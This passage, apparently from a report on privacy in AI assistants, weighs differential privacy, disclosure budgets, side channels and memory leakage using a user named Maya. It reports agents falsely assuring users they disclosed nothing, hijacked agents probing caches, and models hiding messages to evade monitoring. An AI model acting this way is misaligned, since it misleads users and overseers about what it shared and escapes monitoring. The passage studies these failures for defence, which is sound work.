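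The method works well for statistics about many people, because the noise needed to hide one person barely changes the total. Maya's assistant has only one person's data, and the useful answer is often the private fact itself. Suppose the colleague asks whether she is free on Thursday, and the assistant randomly gives the wrong answer just often enough to satisfy the definition:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Chance of a true answer |
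|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95.3% |

At ε = 1, more than a quarter of the answers are wrong, so Maya could end up with a dinner on a treatment day. At ε = 3, most answers are right, but one answer can shift the odds by more than the raw-food clue did. The ε values also add up. If ten answers share a total of 1 equally, each gets 0.1 and is little more reliable than a coin toss. Lahjouji and Colaco describe accounting for a whole session as an open problem.

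Differential privacy suits questions where an approximate answer is enough. The company could use it to estimate how many users' logs show a certain restaurant page requesting medical records. For dates, the history agent can add randomness without lying by offering two of Maya's free evenings, picked at random. A single missing Thursday then reveals very little, though the agent will still never offer a treatment day.

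### A limit on the total

Another approach is to limit what the assistant discloses overall. The version of MNC with a limit on total risk estimates how much an observer could infer from everything it has disclosed so far. Each new answer costs as much as it raises that estimate. Once no suitable answer fits within the limit, the system delegates the work, asks the user or gives up. Xu and colleagues tried five limits:

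| Limit | Task success | Excess leakage (points) | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 | 4.7% |

Xu and colleagues recommend a limit of 0.5, but MNC without any limit also leaked 3.5 points in the main experiment and completed slightly more tasks. Only the two tightest limits leaked clearly less, and they completed far fewer tasks.

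A limit also depends on an accurate risk estimate, and it has to cover more than one conversation. For He and colleagues' specially trained agent, the observer's advantage grew from 4.5 in one session to 9.4 over eight. Maya's gate should therefore keep a running total for each recipient, and a joint one for recipients who might share information. It can't detect every such connection, since the restaurant and the taxi firm may use the same booking company.

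### Response times, message sizes and shared caches

A side channel doesn't depend on what the messages contain. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which someone who saw only an agent's network traffic could infer traits of its user.

Response time can reveal something about the history. The history agent may take longer to find a free evening in a month full of appointments. Fixed reply times hide this delay, as they hide approval delays, but they don't hide how heavily an agent loads a machine it shares with others. Lampson identified this load in 1973 as a channel through which information can leak.

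Message size can also reveal private information, because encryption hides the words but usually not their length. "Tuesday" is the only day of the week with seven letters, so an eavesdropper could recognise it from its length. If the history agent sends a slot number of fixed length instead, every answer is the same size. Free text needs padding, meaningless characters added until all messages are the same size. When a model sends its reply a word or so at a time, the service has to pad each piece or send larger batches. Trail of Bits found a weakness of this kind in WhatsApp's private AI system, which didn't mask the size of the model's output. Padding doesn't hide the fact that a message was sent, or when it was sent.

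With prompt caching, the provider keeps the processed form of a prompt's opening and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. This saves computation and lets the reply start sooner. If different users share a cache, a quick reply can show that someone else recently sent the same opening. Shahriar and colleagues mention similar, older attacks in web browsers, in which one website used cache timing to learn about a user's activity on another.

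The remedy is to give each user a separate cache. Maya's two agents need separate caches too, or a hijacked task agent could test guesses about the history agent's prompts. The provider can still share the cached form of its own standing instructions, which contain nothing private, so it keeps some of the savings.

Cooperating models could also hide information in ordinary-looking messages, which Reid and colleagues list as one way agents might evade monitoring. Restricting answers to a short fixed list limits how much the models could hide but doesn't prevent it entirely.

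### What stays behind after access ends

Withdrawing an assistant's access to data doesn't remove what it has already derived from that data, as with dots' retained memories. Saved summaries lose the original wording but keep most of the meaning. Li, Xiao and colleagues cite a test in which storing key facts instead of full conversations reduced the extraction of planted strings by 64% to 76%, while the assistant still remembered nearly as much about the user.

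Removing the name of an illness doesn't solve this either. Huang and colleagues removed the names of sensitive attributes from the stored records but kept the surrounding facts, such as a list of diabetes supplies. With the privacy prompt, the recipient's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the names were left in.

Lahjouji and Colaco surveyed controls and found none that fully meets the duty to delete or revoke what an agent has written to memory. If each memory has a label listing the records it came from, a program can delete everything labeled as derived from the calendar. Giving each memory an expiry date removes some of what the labels miss. Neither method deletes the copies that restaurants and other outside parties hold.

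The task agent can also build its own history. Suppose it keeps a record of every evening it has offered, and a free Thursday has an even chance of appearing in an offer. If ten treatment Thursdays in a row were missing from the record, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 1,024. The task agent, or anyone who hijacked it, could find the pattern without reading Maya's calendar.

AgentTell shows how readily an agent carries information from one task into the next. The user told the agent not to tell any website about other accounts or personal details. The agent read a private fact on one website, such as the user's trade union membership, then did an unrelated job on another. The second site offered options matching different possible facts, plus a general option that worked equally well.

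Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that held a private fact picked the matching option 61.1% of the time. In the trade-union case, where the agent could register for an event through the union or as an individual, the figure was 90.3%. These figures include any matches that the agent would have picked without knowing the fact. When an agent had written in its own notes that it must not share the information, it still leaked it in 56.7% of sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message wrongly assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

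Starting the task agent with a fresh context window and an empty memory for every booking prevents this carry-over. The history agent can keep Maya's lasting preferences and pass on the relevant ones each time. The restaurant's booking system will still have a record of her bookings, and after a year of dinners that record may show that she never books on Thursdays.
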